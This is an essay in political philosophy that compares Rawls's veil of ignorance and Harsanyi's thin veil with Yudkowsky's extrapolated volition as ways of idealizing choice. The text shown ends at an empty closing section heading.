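# Removing knowledge or adding it: the veil of ignorance and extrapolated volition compared

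## Why theories replace real choosers with imagined ones

Hypothetical choice is a method moral and political philosophers use to work out which institutions are just or what would be good for a person. They describe a chooser in better conditions than real choosers face and work out what that chooser would pick. Social contract theorists such as Thomas Hobbes and John Locke reasoned this way in the seventeenth century when they asked what kind of government people without one would agree to set up. Later writers kept the method but disagreed about how to improve the chooser.

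Some theories take information away from the chooser. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice for their society without knowing their own place in it, and the economist John Harsanyi had earlier imagined a chooser with an equal chance of being anyone. Full-information theories instead add information, defining a person's good as what they would want, or would want for their actual self, if they were fully informed and rational. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI safety, applied a similar idea to the wishes of humanity as a whole.

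Ignorance and knowledge can both count as improvements because a choice can go wrong in different ways.

### Partial choosers and mistaken choosers

A real choice, such as a vote on a new tax, reflects what the voter would have to pay, what they believe the tax will do, and how long they have thought about it. Counting the votes doesn't separate these influences. Two faults in particular make the count a poor guide to what is just or good, and they are easy to confuse.

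One fault of real choosers is partiality, which means giving extra weight to oneself or one's own group. In the *Second Treatise* (online copy, Pepperdine School of Public Policy), his main work on government, Locke expects readers to object that people should not judge their own cases, since self-love will make them favour themselves and their friends. He agrees, and proposes civil government as the remedy. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1971) gives an example of the same fault. A man who knew that he was wealthy might find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare count as unjust. If he knew that he was poor, he would most likely propose the opposite. In either case, he may be right about all the facts, including what the taxes cost and whom they help, and still propose the principle that benefits him financially.

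The other fault is error, which occurs when the chooser has a false belief, lacks a true one, or reasons badly. The standard example comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request for box A Fred's "decision", and the sense in which Fred wants box B all along his "volition". Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but would not get him the diamond. Nobody else has a stake in the boxes, so partiality is not involved.

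Correcting one of these faults need not correct the other. Rawls's rich man already shows that a chooser can have every relevant fact and remain partial, and an experiment in Sweden suggests how this might look in practice. In *Richer (and Holier) Than Thou*, Karadja, Möllerström and Seim (2017) found that most people in their survey thought they were poorer, relative to others, than they really were. The researchers then told some of them their true position. Those who learned that they were richer than they had thought wanted less redistribution of income, which suited their financial interests. The effect came from people who already leaned to the right and who thought that taxes distort the economy and that effort matters more than luck. The news may have led them to apply a view about fairness as much as it made them want to keep their money, but it did not make them impartial in either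 case.

The reverse case is an American who gives equal weight to every human being, foreigners included, but believes that foreign aid takes up a quarter of the federal budget. This person is already impartial but may still want aid cut, thinking that so large a share must deprive other good causes of money. The false belief is common. When KFF (2025), a health policy organisation, polled 1,322 US adults in February 2025, they guessed on average that aid took 26% of the budget. The true figure is about 1%. Once respondents heard this, the share who said the country had been spending too much on aid fell from 58% to 34%, with drops of 31 percentage points among Republicans and 14 among Democrats.

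The poll did not measure how impartial its respondents were, so it cannot show that impartial people go wrong. It does show that an opinion can depend heavily on one number. A brief from Florida State University, IGC (2026), reports a pattern that resembles Fred's case. When people are asked how much the country should spend on aid, they name amounts far above what it spends. Many of them ask for a cut even though the amount they name would require an increase.

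Better information does not remove all disagreement either. A third of KFF's respondents still thought the spending was too high after learning the figure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls expected people to keep disagreeing about facts, religion and morals however impartial and altruistic they were, because human knowledge and judgment are limited and people's experiences vary widely.

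### Five kinds of information

"More information" and "less information" are too coarse to describe what the imagined choosers know. Rawls needed finer categories because his theory releases information in stages as the questions become more specific. The revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999) distinguishes three kinds: the principles of social theory; general facts about a particular society, such as its size and level of wealth; and facts about individuals, such as their social position, talents and interests. To compare his chooser with Yudkowsky's, it helps to divide the facts about individuals in two and add a category for arguments, making five kinds in all.

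- General facts are the laws and regularities of economics, politics and psychology. How people tend to respond when a tax rises is a general fact.
- Facts about one's own society include how rich it is, what institutions it has and which generation is now alive.
- Identity knowledge is knowing which person in the situation is oneself: the landlord or the tenant, the healthy sister or the sick one.
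- Knowledge of one's own aims covers one's conception of the good, meaning one's view of what makes life worth living and the goals that follow from it. It also covers one's motives and temperament, including how one feels about risk.
- Knowledge of arguments is acquaintance with the reasons for and against a view, together with the time and ability to weigh them.

People can lack arguments or self-knowledge without being ignorant of anything in the outside world. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on the AI alignment reference website Arbital, gives an example of each. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family lacks an argument, and might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time. Someone else campaigns to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believes the motive is kindness. This person lacks self-knowledge, because a printout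 of their emotions would reveal a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and seeing it would change their mind.

Knowledge of one's own identity differs from the other kinds of knowledge. It is sound, and in most of life a person could hardly act without it, but the rich man uses it to tailor his principle to his own interests.

### The original position and the veil of ignorance

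The original position is Rawls's imagined situation in which the members of a society, whom he calls the parties, agree on the principles of justice that will govern it. All have an equal right to make proposals and give reasons. Each tries to do as well as possible for themselves and, being free of envy, would not accept a loss just so that others have less. Rawls did not suppose that such a meeting ever took place or could. He wrote that anyone can take up this point of view at any time by arguing for principles of justice under the same restrictions as the parties.

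The veil of ignorance is the rule that denies the parties certain information so that no one can design principles to suit their own case. Rawls's version is a thick veil. The parties do not know their class, talents or strength, or their own aims, including their attitude to risk. They also do not know the facts about their own society, such as its wealth or which generation they belong to, and they have no basis for working out how probable any of these things are. They do keep general knowledge. Rawls presumed that they know whatever general facts affect the choice, which is more economics and psychology than most real voters know. Because the parties reason equally well and nothing they know sets them apart, the same arguments convince all of them.

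A veil of this kind removes beliefs without adding false ones. Rawls insisted on the difference, writing that "an absence of information is not misinformation". The parties have no beliefs about who they are, so they do not think they are poor, or average, or anyone in particular.

A thin veil hides little more than which person the chooser is. Harsanyi's chooser, who is behind such a veil, knows everyone's desires and circumstances and has an equal chance of turning out to be any person.

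Choosers who do not know who they will be are choosing among gambles, and Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about how they should choose. Utility is a number for how well things go for a person, measured by either happiness or the satisfaction of their preferences. Average utility is the sum of everyone's utility divided by the number of people. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls compared it to the choice a person would make if an enemy were assigning their place in society, though he added that the choosers should not actually believe in such an enemy.

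The two standards can easily part company. Take two possible societies with three people in each.

| | Worst-off person | Middle person | Best-off person | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 2 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Society B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

A chooser who follows maximin picks society B, because its worst place is worth 5 and A's is worth only 2. Anyone who wants the highest average picks A. So does a chooser who has a one-in-three chance of each place and maximizes expected utility, because expected utility is then the same as the average. For A, that is (2 + 9 + 13) / 3 = 8.

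### Extrapolated volition

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, reasoned better and understood themselves better. People use a small version of this idea in everyday help, as in Arbital's example of a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, but there is lemonade, so you bring that, assuming your friend would have asked for it had they known what you know. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026; *Position* for short) describes the general move as a shift from revealed preference, the economist's term for the wants that people's actual choices show, to an idealized target.

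Arbital lists three directions in which Yudkowsky would extend a person's thinking: more knowledge of facts and likely outcomes, consideration of more arguments, and greater self-knowledge, with some added self-control. In terms of the five kinds, extrapolation adds general facts, facts about one's own society, arguments and knowledge of one's own aims. It also adds particular facts, such as which box holds the diamond. It doesn't change a person's knowledge of who they are. After Fred learns where the diamond is, he still knows that he is Fred and still wants the diamond for himself.

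Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI act on the wishes that humanity's extrapolated volitions share. It also covers how people would develop together and how their wishes combine, but it starts by making these additions to each person.

| Kind of information | Rawls's thick veil | Harsanyi's thin veil | Extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | Available in full | Available | Added |
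| Facts about one's own society | Hidden | Available | Added |
| Identity knowledge | Hidden | Hidden | Left as it is |
| Knowledge of one's own aims | Hidden | Everyone's aims available, but not which are one's own | Added |
| Knowledge of arguments | Available equally to all | Available | Added |

### Different questions

Rawls and Yudkowsky were answering different questions. Rawls wanted principles for the basic structure of society, by which he meant its constitution, its system of property and markets, and the legal form of the family. His principles do not cover how a person should share goods among needy people they know, and he warned that common-sense intuitions about such cases may be a poor guide to designing a society. In a later essay, *Justice As Fairness*, he described his theory as a moral conception worked out for political, social and economic institutions, in particular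 those of a modern constitutional democracy, and did not assume that it would extend to other societies or to morality in general.

Yudkowsky asked what to do with a very powerful AI if its makers could already get it to pursue a chosen goal. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* proposes CEV as an answer but warns against trying it with the first such AI. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise presents CEV as an attempt to settle what a superintelligence that shapes the future should optimize for. Arbital separates this engineering proposal from the use of extrapolated volition as a theory of what the word "right" means. Someone could accept that a person's extrapolated volition determines what is right and still think it reckless to build a machine that acts on everyone's extrapolated volition.

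The two answers also differ in form. Rawls's parties produce a short list of public principles, which citizens can learn and use to criticise their own laws. CEV is a procedure that a machine would run on detailed knowledge of human minds, and nobody can say in advance what it would recommend. Rawls's principles do not settle which box to hand to Fred. Even if we knew what Fred would want with full knowledge, we would still need to decide how to weigh his wishes against his neighbour's.

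## What Rawls's thick veil hides, and why

Rawls designed the original position to decide between conflicting claims, such as those of rich and poor taxpayers. Hiding from the rich man that he is rich would be enough to stop him from arguing for low taxes, but Rawls hides far more than that. In section 24 of *A Theory of Justice*, where he describes the veil in full, he argues that fairness requires hiding this much and that the parties could not otherwise agree on anything definite. The argument from fairness is the better one.

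### What the parties know

Besides their class and talents, the parties do not know their race or gender, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Each party knows that they have a plan of life but not what it contains, so a devout party does not know that they are devout. The parties also do not know whether they tend to be optimistic or pessimistic, or how much they dislike risk. Someone who knew they enjoyed a gamble might argue for a society with a few enormous prizes, fitting the principles to their temperament much as the rich man fits them to his wealth.

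Rawls hides from the parties the state of their society and the generation they belong to, partly because questions of justice arise between generations as well as within them. People living now decide how much to save for their successors and how much of the natural environment to leave them. Rawls also mentions genetic policy, as a theoretical case. The parties therefore have to pick principles whose consequences they could live with in any generation.

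The one thing they know about their own society is that it is in what Rawls calls the circumstances of justice. These are the conditions, largely as David Hume described them, in which people need rules for sharing and can follow them. Goods are scarce, but not so scarce that cooperation breaks down. People have roughly similar powers, so no one can dominate the rest, and their different plans lead them to make conflicting claims. A community of saints who all served the same ideal would not need principles of justice, because they could settle any dispute by asking what the ideal required.

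The parties keep all their general knowledge because principles have to work among human beings. They can use psychology, for instance, to reject a principle that people would never come to care about, even if they grew up under institutions that satisfied it. A society with such a principle would have trouble holding together. But Rawls also thinks citizens should be able to see the grounds for their principles of justice, so if two sets of principles are otherwise equally good, he prefers the one that depends on simpler facts and less calculation. He thinks this favours his own principles over utilitarian ones.

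### Choosing without knowing one's aims

The parties do not know what they want, so Rawls has them choose on the basis of primary goods, which are things a rational person would want more of, whatever else they wanted. The main ones are rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and a sense of one's own worth. The parties try to get as much of these as they can, assuming this will help with their plans. Some of them may belong to a religion that tells them to live in poverty, but Rawls points out that nobody has to accept a larger share than they want.

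Rawls argues that parties who reason this way would choose two principles. One gives everyone the same basic liberties. The other requires fair equality of opportunity and permits inequalities of wealth and authority only where they benefit the worst-off. He calls this last condition the difference principle.

### Why nobody can bargain

The veil's most direct effect is that the parties cannot tailor principles to themselves. Rawls gives the deliberately silly example of special privileges for people exactly six feet tall or born on a sunny day. No party could tell whether such a rule would help them, and every rule restricts what people may do, so no one has reason to propose it. The same goes for a principle that makes basic rights depend on skin colour, and Rawls says that in the original position explicitly racist principles are irrational as well as unjust.

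The veil also makes bargaining pointless. In an ordinary negotiation, one side can refuse to sign until it gets better terms. A party behind the veil could still refuse, but it would not know which terms were better for it. A group could not gang up on the rest either, because its members would not know what they had in common.

Because the same arguments convince every party, Rawls concludes that we can study the agreement by looking at one party picked at random. He imagines a referee who passes proposals between the parties, forbids coalitions and announces when they have agreed. He then says the referee would be unnecessary. This makes the original position look more like one person thinking than like a negotiation. Rawls keeps the word "contract" anyway, partly because it suggests that the principles must be acceptable to everyone and that everyone will know what they are.

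Rawls admits that the veil fails in one case. The parties do not know which generation they belong to, but they do know they all belong to the same one. They could agree to save nothing for their successors and lose nothing themselves, because earlier generations have either saved or not, and nothing the parties decide can change that. The veil hides the differences between people, so it does not help with a bias they all share. Rawls adds assumptions to deal with this, for example that the parties must choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

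### The trumpeter and the pianist

Rawls uses an example from Richard Braithwaite (1955) to show what happens when bargainers do know who they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem. In his example, two neighbours who can hear each other play music want a fair way to divide up the evenings. Matthew plays jazz on the trumpet, and Luke plays classical music on the piano.

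If they fail to agree, both may end up playing at once. Luke hates this and would rather have silence. Matthew would rather play through the noise than not play at all. Luke therefore has more to fear if they don't agree, which gives Matthew what Rawls calls a threat advantage. Braithwaite's method accounts for how each man would fare without a deal and gives Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's, or about 60% of the total.

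Matthew gets the extra evenings only because he minds the noise less. He does not need the practice more, and he has done nothing to earn the time. Rawls gives a more extreme example, in which Matthew plays the drums and does not care whether Luke is playing his violin sonatas. By the same method, it would be fair for Matthew to drum whenever and as long as he liked. Rawls concludes that we cannot use a theory of bargaining to determine what is fair if it starts from whatever preferences and advantages people happen to have. The starting point must itself be morally acceptable, and he proposes the original position to meet that requirement.

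A chooser who did not know whether he was Matthew or Luke would gain nothing from Matthew's threat. He might divide the evenings equally or give more to whichever man suffered more from the noise, but he would have no reason to give a man more evenings for minding it less.

Something similar can happen with a constitution. In Locke's version of the social contract, the people who set up a government know their own sex, race and wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Rawls's reading of Locke, explains how they could end up with a state in which only men with enough property may vote. Everyone else might rationally agree, because even a government in which they had no say would be better for them than none, and those with property can use this to get better terms for themselves.

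### The case for using all available knowledge

Matthew and Luke already know all the relevant facts, so telling them more would not make the division any fairer. But the example does not show that informed people must bargain this way. Matthew could recognize his advantage and choose not to use it. Rawls therefore still has to answer an objection he raises himself, that people should choose principles in light of everything they know.

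Rawls replies, in part, that if the parties had full information and all had to agree, they could decide only "a few rather obvious cases". A rich man and a poor man might both accept a law against murder, but they would still disagree about taxes. The veil makes it reasonable to require that everyone agree.

Rawls also replies to Ralph Barton Perry, an American philosopher who did propose an informed agreement. In *General Theory of Value* (1926), Perry held that the right action is the one that best promotes the aims people would agree on after reflection, if they knew all the circumstances and cared about one another's interests. Rawls objects that Perry never works out what these people would agree on, and that nobody could do so without a far more detailed account, including how strong their benevolence is. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* illustrates this with the question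 of whether they should care about other people's good half as much as their own, or a fifth as much. If they care about everyone equally, they don't need an agreement, because a single impartial spectator could make the decision.

Rawls thinks he can get much the same effect as benevolence with simpler assumptions. His parties take no interest in one another, but since any of them could turn out to be anyone, each has to consider how a principle would affect every position in society.

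The reply about unanimity is convincing if people press every advantage they have, but less so if they hold back. In later work on political legitimacy, the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that people could reach unanimity while remaining in many respects as they are, provided they are reasonable and willing to modify their claims and motives. If he is right, people can reach unanimity without forgetting who they are, though the condition is demanding and someone would still have to say how much each person should give up. That problem is close to the difficulty Rawls found in Perry.

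The reply to Perry shows that his standard is hard to apply, not that it is wrong. Rawls allows that the bargaining problem under full information might have a solution in theory, and says only that we could not find it, "at present anyway". That is a limit on human calculation, and Yudkowsky's proposal would have a machine do the calculation.

Ignorance does not guarantee a definite answer either. The economist Amartya Sen has objected that Rawls's parties might find several principles reasonable and be unable to choose among them. Harsanyi thought that a rational chooser behind a veil would choose to maximize average utility. In a preface dated 1990, Rawls wrote that the case for the difference principle was less evident than the case for equal liberties and fair opportunity, and was unlikely ever to be as strong. People who have studied Rawls's parties closely still disagree about what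 they would choose, though these parties may be easier to reason about than Perry's.

Rawls also argues from fairness. If the parties know particular facts about themselves, he says, arbitrary circumstances will bias the result. This would be true even if the bargaining problem were easy to solve. Braithwaite calculated how many evenings each musician should play, and his solution still gave Matthew more evenings because he could put up with the noise. The fairness argument applies most clearly to knowledge of who one is. It less obviously requires Rawls to hide the condition of society and everyone's desires, both of which Harsanyi's thinner veil leaves in view.

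Rawls also says that he wants to "define the original position so that we get the desired solution". He thinks that the principles have to match our firmest convictions about justice, and that a bad match is a reason to revise either the description of the original position or the convictions. But he also requires each condition to be plausible in its own right, so he isn't free to pick whatever conditions would produce the principles he wants. He expects most readers to believe already that nobody should gain from being born rich or talented when people choose principles, and the original position offers little to persuade a reader who rejects that idea.

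### Whether hiding aims is neutral

Few people would say that being rich entitles someone to principles that favour the rich, so it is easy to accept that the parties should not know their wealth. It is harder to accept that they should not know their aims. A woman who wants her society to live by the rules of her religion may believe that this would be best for everyone, including people who don't share her faith. She may be wrong, but unlike a rich man who wants principles that favour the rich, she is not asking for a private advantage.

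Nagel raised this difficulty in *Rawls on Justice*, his 1973 review of Rawls's book. He asked why people should commit themselves to principles that might go against their deepest convictions, when they would accept those principles only because they did not know their convictions. He also argued that hiding the parties' aims is not equally fair to all of them, because primary goods are more useful for some ways of life than for others. Someone who wants to start a business or travel the world can do a lot with money and personal freedom. Someone who thinks that a good life is possible only in a close community with shared worship and common property cannot get it simply by having a larger income, because they need other people to live in the same way. Nagel concluded that the original position is biased towards individualism.

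Davies, in *John Rawls and the Veil of Ignorance*, says that Rawls hides the parties' values from them because he believes the state should be neutral between views about what is valuable. Rawls can answer part of Nagel's objection by pointing out that his principles leave people free to form religious communities and to care more about others than about themselves. The parties lack interest in one another only in the original position. But freedom of association does not help someone who needs the whole society to share their way of life, and Rawls does not promise that it will. In *Justice As Fairness*, he says that churches must respect equal liberty of conscience.

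Rawls also changed his account of primary goods. The 1990 preface says that the original book left it unclear whether something counts as a primary good because of human psychology alone, or also because of a moral ideal of the person. He chose the moral ideal, so primary goods are now what people need as free and equal citizens, who can form and revise a conception of the good and act from a sense of justice. This concedes a good part of Nagel's point, because a party who aims for as many primary goods as possible is already relying on that ideal, and the party's choice is not neutral towards people who reject it.

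Rawls offers a political argument in place of full neutrality. Since the Reformation, he says in *Justice As Fairness*, people in modern societies have held irreconcilable conceptions of the good, and they cannot reach public agreement on any one of them. He thinks the only alternative to toleration is for the state to impose a view by force. This gives the devout woman a reason to leave her religion out of the choice of principles, since otherwise her neighbours could use the state to impose theirs. She may accept that reason, though she will find it less persuasive if she is confident that her side would win.

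### A chooser who is no one in particular

In *The Procedural Republic and the Unencumbered Self*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel argues that the veil depends on a mistaken picture of what a person is. If the parties can choose without knowing any of their aims, he says, Rawls must think that a person exists before their aims and apart from them. Sandel calls this the "unencumbered self". Such a person can have commitments, but could give up any of them without calling into question who they are. They can join a community to cooperate with others, but belonging to it cannot be part of who they are. Sandel thinks that we cannot make sense of our moral and political lives in these terms. Many people would say that being a mother or a Catholic is part of who they are.

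Rawls's book gives this reading some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position*, Rawls linked the original position to Kant's idea of free and rational beings, and said that it resembles the point of view of "noumenal selves". In Kant, a noumenal self is the self considered apart from everything we can observe about it, which is close to the self that Sandel objects to.

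In *Justice As Fairness*, Rawls answers that the original position is a "device of representation". The parties show which reasons count when people argue about justice, and people can reason as the parties do without committing themselves to a theory of the self. Rawls compares this to playing Monopoly, which does not commit the players to thinking that they are landlords in a desperate rivalry. He also accepts much of what Sandel says about real people, and grants that citizens may find it "simply unthinkable" to see themselves apart from their religion or their loyalties. But he claims that their standing as citizens does not depend on these things. A man who converts may feel that he has become a different person, but he keeps the same rights.

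Other writers have defended Rawls along similar lines. Piper (1987), in *Personal Continuity and Instrumental Rationality in Rawls' Theory of Justice*, points out that several objections to Rawls assume that the parties are mature people who will live in the society they are choosing for, as if the original position were one more event in their lives. On that assumption, the veil would be a kind of amnesia, and it would make sense to ask who is left once a person's aims are gone. *Reassessing the Self* (2025) makes the related criticism that Sandel confuses the hypothetical parties with real moral persons as Rawls describes them.

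I think that this answers the objection as one about the nature of the self.

 

What Rawls says about the self doesn't settle whether he is right to ask people to set aside some of their deepest convictions when they argue about the basic structure of society. A devout woman can argue for freedom of worship, since she would want it whatever her religion turned out to be. But she cannot argue that the law should follow her church because its teachings are true. She could agree with everything Rawls says about the self and still think he has ruled out her most important reason.

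## How much to hide: Harsanyi's thinner veil and the dispute with Rawls

Harsanyi's chooser, who lacks only the knowledge of which person they are, does not have to set aside the devout woman's religion. Harsanyi thought this much ignorance was enough for a moral judgment, and that anyone who reasoned well behind such a thin veil would arrive at utilitarianism, the position Rawls built his theory to replace.

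Harsanyi set out the idea in a two-page note in 1953, before Rawls had published anything on the original position, and developed it in a longer paper in 1955. He defended it against Rawls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, a review of Rawls's book (Harsanyi, 1975).

### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi imagines a man who prefers capitalism to socialism because he is a wealthy capitalist and would be a minor official at best under socialism. This is only a personal preference. To make a moral judgment, he has to compare the two systems as if he did not know his position in either. He cannot forget that he is rich, but Harsanyi asks only for a serious effort to disregard it.

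Suppose a society has n members. The chooser assumes a probability of 1/n of taking the place of each member, from the best-off to the worst-off.

The chooser also takes on the tastes of whoever they become. Mongin's *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (2001) traces this condition to a footnote in Harsanyi's 1955 paper. In 1945, the economist William Vickrey had proposed a chooser with an equal chance of landing in each position, but that chooser considers only the different incomes and judges them by the tastes they already have.

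Harsanyi illustrates why tastes matter with a dormitory that serves a lot of fish. To judge whether this is fair to the students, we have to ask whether they like fish, not whether we do. Suppose one student gets a utility of 8 from a fish menu and 4 from a meat menu, while three others get 2 from fish and 6 from meat. A chooser who loves fish, and who imagines living in each student's room but keeping his own tastes, expects 8 from the fish menu in every room. If he instead imagines having each student's tastes, he expects (8 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 3.5 from fish and (4 + 6 + 6 + 6) / 4 = 5.5 from meat.

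That calculation is an expected utility. The chooser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. If U_i is the utility of person i, and W is the value of a society to the chooser, then:

W = (1/n)U_1 + (1/n)U_2 + … + (1/n)U_n = (1/n)ΣU_i

Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone in the society, so their expected utility is the society's average utility. A chooser who wants only to do well for themselves will therefore rank societies just as a utilitarian would.

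### Adding up different people's utilities

The formula makes sense only if we can measure everyone's utility on the same scale. Rawls doubted that we could do this well enough to define justice. Harsanyi replied that we compare people's utilities all the time, for example when we decide which friend needs our help more.

Harsanyi bases these comparisons on the assumption that the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. If I had your biological inheritance and had lived your life, I would presumably have your utility function, the rule that assigns a utility to each situation. So when I compare your utility with mine, I am comparing how well off I am now with how well off I would be with your circumstances and background. I could do this without error if I had complete knowledge of the laws and of both of us. Real comparisons are often wrong, but Harsanyi says that so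 are many other judgments we cannot avoid making.

Rawls has a further objection, which better knowledge of psychology would not remove. Someone considering an ordinary gamble values every outcome by their own aims. Harsanyi's chooser has no aims of their own and values each outcome by the aims of a different person. Rawls doubts that the total of these values means anything. I can work out what a monk's income and housing would be worth to me, but the monk values his whole way of life by his aims, not mine.

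Mongin argues that even if Harsanyi's psychological laws were true and everyone knew them, they would let people predict how well a life satisfies the person living it but wouldn't settle which life people would prefer to live. He adapts a fable by La Fontaine in which a rich, worried banker lives near a poor, cheerful shoemaker, and each would rather be the other. Both could know exactly how satisfied each man is and still disagree about which man it is better to be.

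If observers can differ in this way, there is no single W. Each observer k has their own:

W_k = (1/n)ΣU_ki

Here U_ki is the utility of person i on the scale that observer k uses. Two perfectly impartial observers could then rank the same two societies differently. To get one formula for everyone, Harsanyi also has to assume that all observers have the same preferences about being one person or another. Mongin argues that the psychological laws do not guarantee this.

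A related problem is that a person's preferences do not fix the size of the numbers that represent them. If we double every utility we assigned to Luke, the pianist, he still prefers the same things in the same order and would still accept the same gambles, but he now counts for twice as much in the average.

One could avoid both problems by treating U as an objective measure of well-being. Mongin finds it roughly plausible that all observers would agree about well-being, but the result would then no longer follow from what rational choosers prefer, so we would need a separate argument for using the expected utility formula.

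### What changes when the chances disappear

Rawls shows where he disagrees with Harsanyi by describing a newcomer who can choose which of several societies to join. At first the newcomer knows their own talents and much about each society, so they can predict how well they would do. Rawls then removes this knowledge in stages. If the newcomer is unsure what job their talents would get them, they can still estimate their chances from what they know. If they know nothing about their talents or likely position, they may assume they have an equal chance of being anyone, and each society's expected utility then equals its average utility. At the last stage Rawls also hides the structure of the societies and what everyone in them wants, and the newcomer still calculates the same way.

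Rawls objects that the newcomer no longer has any evidence to calculate from. The equal chances come from the principle of insufficient reason, under which we treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no evidence about them. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied it to drawing a ball from one of two urns. If we don't know which urn we have, we should assume each is equally likely. Rawls doesn't think this is good enough for a choice that will shape the lives of the parties' descendants. He wants probabilities to rest on known facts, but the thick veil hides the relevant ones.

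Without probabilities, the parties cannot maximize expected utility, and maximin becomes a candidate. But Rawls does not claim that it is the right rule whenever we are ignorant. He calls it unusual and, borrowing from the economist William Fellner, lists three conditions that make it reasonable:

- The chooser cannot estimate the probabilities, or can do so only very insecurely.
- The chooser cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
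- The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The thick veil explains only why the parties lack probabilities. For the rest of his argument, Rawls relies on his claims that his two principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum and that other principles might not. He imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the highest average happiness in their circumstances, and that he would have chosen the principle of average utility even at the risk of being a slave himself. Rawls says the slaves cannot answer that nobody ever took this gamble, because Rawls's own theory also relies on a hypothetical choice. They have to show that the parties would reject the slaveholder's principle.

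Utilitarians usually reply that slavery does not in fact maximize happiness. Rawls thinks the parties would rather secure their freedom directly than depend on a calculation that might favor slavery. This is a good reason to protect basic liberties, but it does not show that the parties should protect every dollar of the poorest person's income as strictly.

### Whether anyone can avoid probabilities

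Harsanyi argues that a rational person cannot avoid using probabilities, even without evidence. He offers a choice between two free bets. One pays $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election, and the other pays $100 if the candidate loses. It would be silly to refuse both, and someone who picks the first is acting as if the candidate has at least a 50% chance. Similarly, someone who follows maximin is acting as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain. Harsanyi sees no reason for the parties to be so sure that they will be the worst-off person in society.

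He also uses Rawls's point about descendants against him. If the original position had really happened, anyone who was not the worst-off person could complain that their ancestor had given that person too much weight. The descendant might have lost a life-saving drug or a place at university as a result.

The bets show that we can describe a person's choices using probabilities, but not that those probabilities have to be equal. Mongin points out that someone could accept Harsanyi's approach to decisions under uncertainty and still reject equal chances. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, disagree about whether ignorance requires equal probabilities. If an observer thought they were more likely to be a farmer than a banker, farmers would count for more in that observer's average.

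Harsanyi gives another defence in a footnote. The equal chances can also express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. This answers Rawls's demand for evidence, because a moral principle does not need to rest on facts about the likely outcome. But Mongin replies that the defence assumes too much of what Harsanyi wanted to prove. The model was supposed to derive equal weights from ignorance, and this defence puts them in at the start.

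### What a gamble reveals

Rawls also objects to the kind of utility that Harsanyi averages, von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which economists infer from the gambles people accept. For example, if getting nothing has a utility of 0 and you are indifferent between a guaranteed holiday and a 50% chance of a car, the car has twice the utility of the holiday. Rawls argues that such utilities reflect people's attitudes to gambling, and that these attitudes have no moral significance.

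Harsanyi replies that they mainly show how much people care about things. A man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 is taking a bad bet in money terms. Harsanyi says he takes it because he badly needs a large sum and hardly minds losing a small one, so $1,000 has at least 1,000 times the utility of $5 for him. Similarly, a student who would take serious personal and financial risks to go to university shows how much they want to go, and Harsanyi sees nothing wrong with giving them priority partly for that reason.

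But a second student might want to go just as much and be more timid. She would take fewer risks for a place, so Harsanyi's method would treat her desire as weaker and give her a lower priority. Harsanyi could say that her caution shows she cares more about what she might lose. That may often be true, but we cannot tell from the gambles alone whether she is cautious or simply less keen.

If we do use these utilities, the two theories may be closer than they look. Rawls expects that any normal person in the original position would be very averse to risk. Utilities that reflected this would give extra weight to gains for people who have little, and he thinks that maximizing average utility might then come close to the difference principle in practice.

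### The antibiotic case

Harsanyi's best-known argument against maximin uses a society of one doctor and two patients. Both patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. With the drug, patient A, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, and patient B, who has terminal cancer, would live a few more months. Harsanyi says that under the difference principle the drug would go to B, who is worse off, while under both utilitarianism and common sense it would go to A, whom it would help much more.

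Rawls answered in 1974 that maximin is a principle for large-scale questions and does not tell doctors how to treat their patients. Harsanyi objected that a whole country also has to decide whether its scarce medical resources should go to the patients who would benefit most or to the sickest ones, and that this decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked whether Rawls thought the basic principles of morality change once a certain number of people are involved.

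This is not quite fair to Rawls. His principles are for the basic structure of society, and whether they apply depends on the kind of thing being regulated, not on how many people it affects. He also measures how badly off people are by their primary goods, such as liberties and income, so a rich cancer patient does not count as one of the worst-off merely because he is dying. These points answer the antibiotic example, but not the question of whether society should give up very large benefits to everyone else for a tiny gain to its poorest members.

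Rawls raises this problem himself with a pair of gambles. One pays either 0 or n, and the other pays either 1/n or 1. Maximin always requires the second gamble, because 1/n is more than 0. When n is a million, this means giving up a chance of winning a million to guarantee a millionth. Rawls agrees that this is irrational but replies that such choices do not arise in real societies. He argues that equal liberties and fair opportunity limit how unequal people can become, and that the better-off earn more because their higher earnings cover the cost of training or help to organize production.

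That reply depends on how economies actually work, and utilitarians give the same kind of answer about slavery. Harsanyi accepts that the two theories would agree in most situations and that maximin can be a useful approximation in studies of taxation, but he thinks utilitarianism gives the better answer whenever the two disagree.

### Losses that no odds could justify

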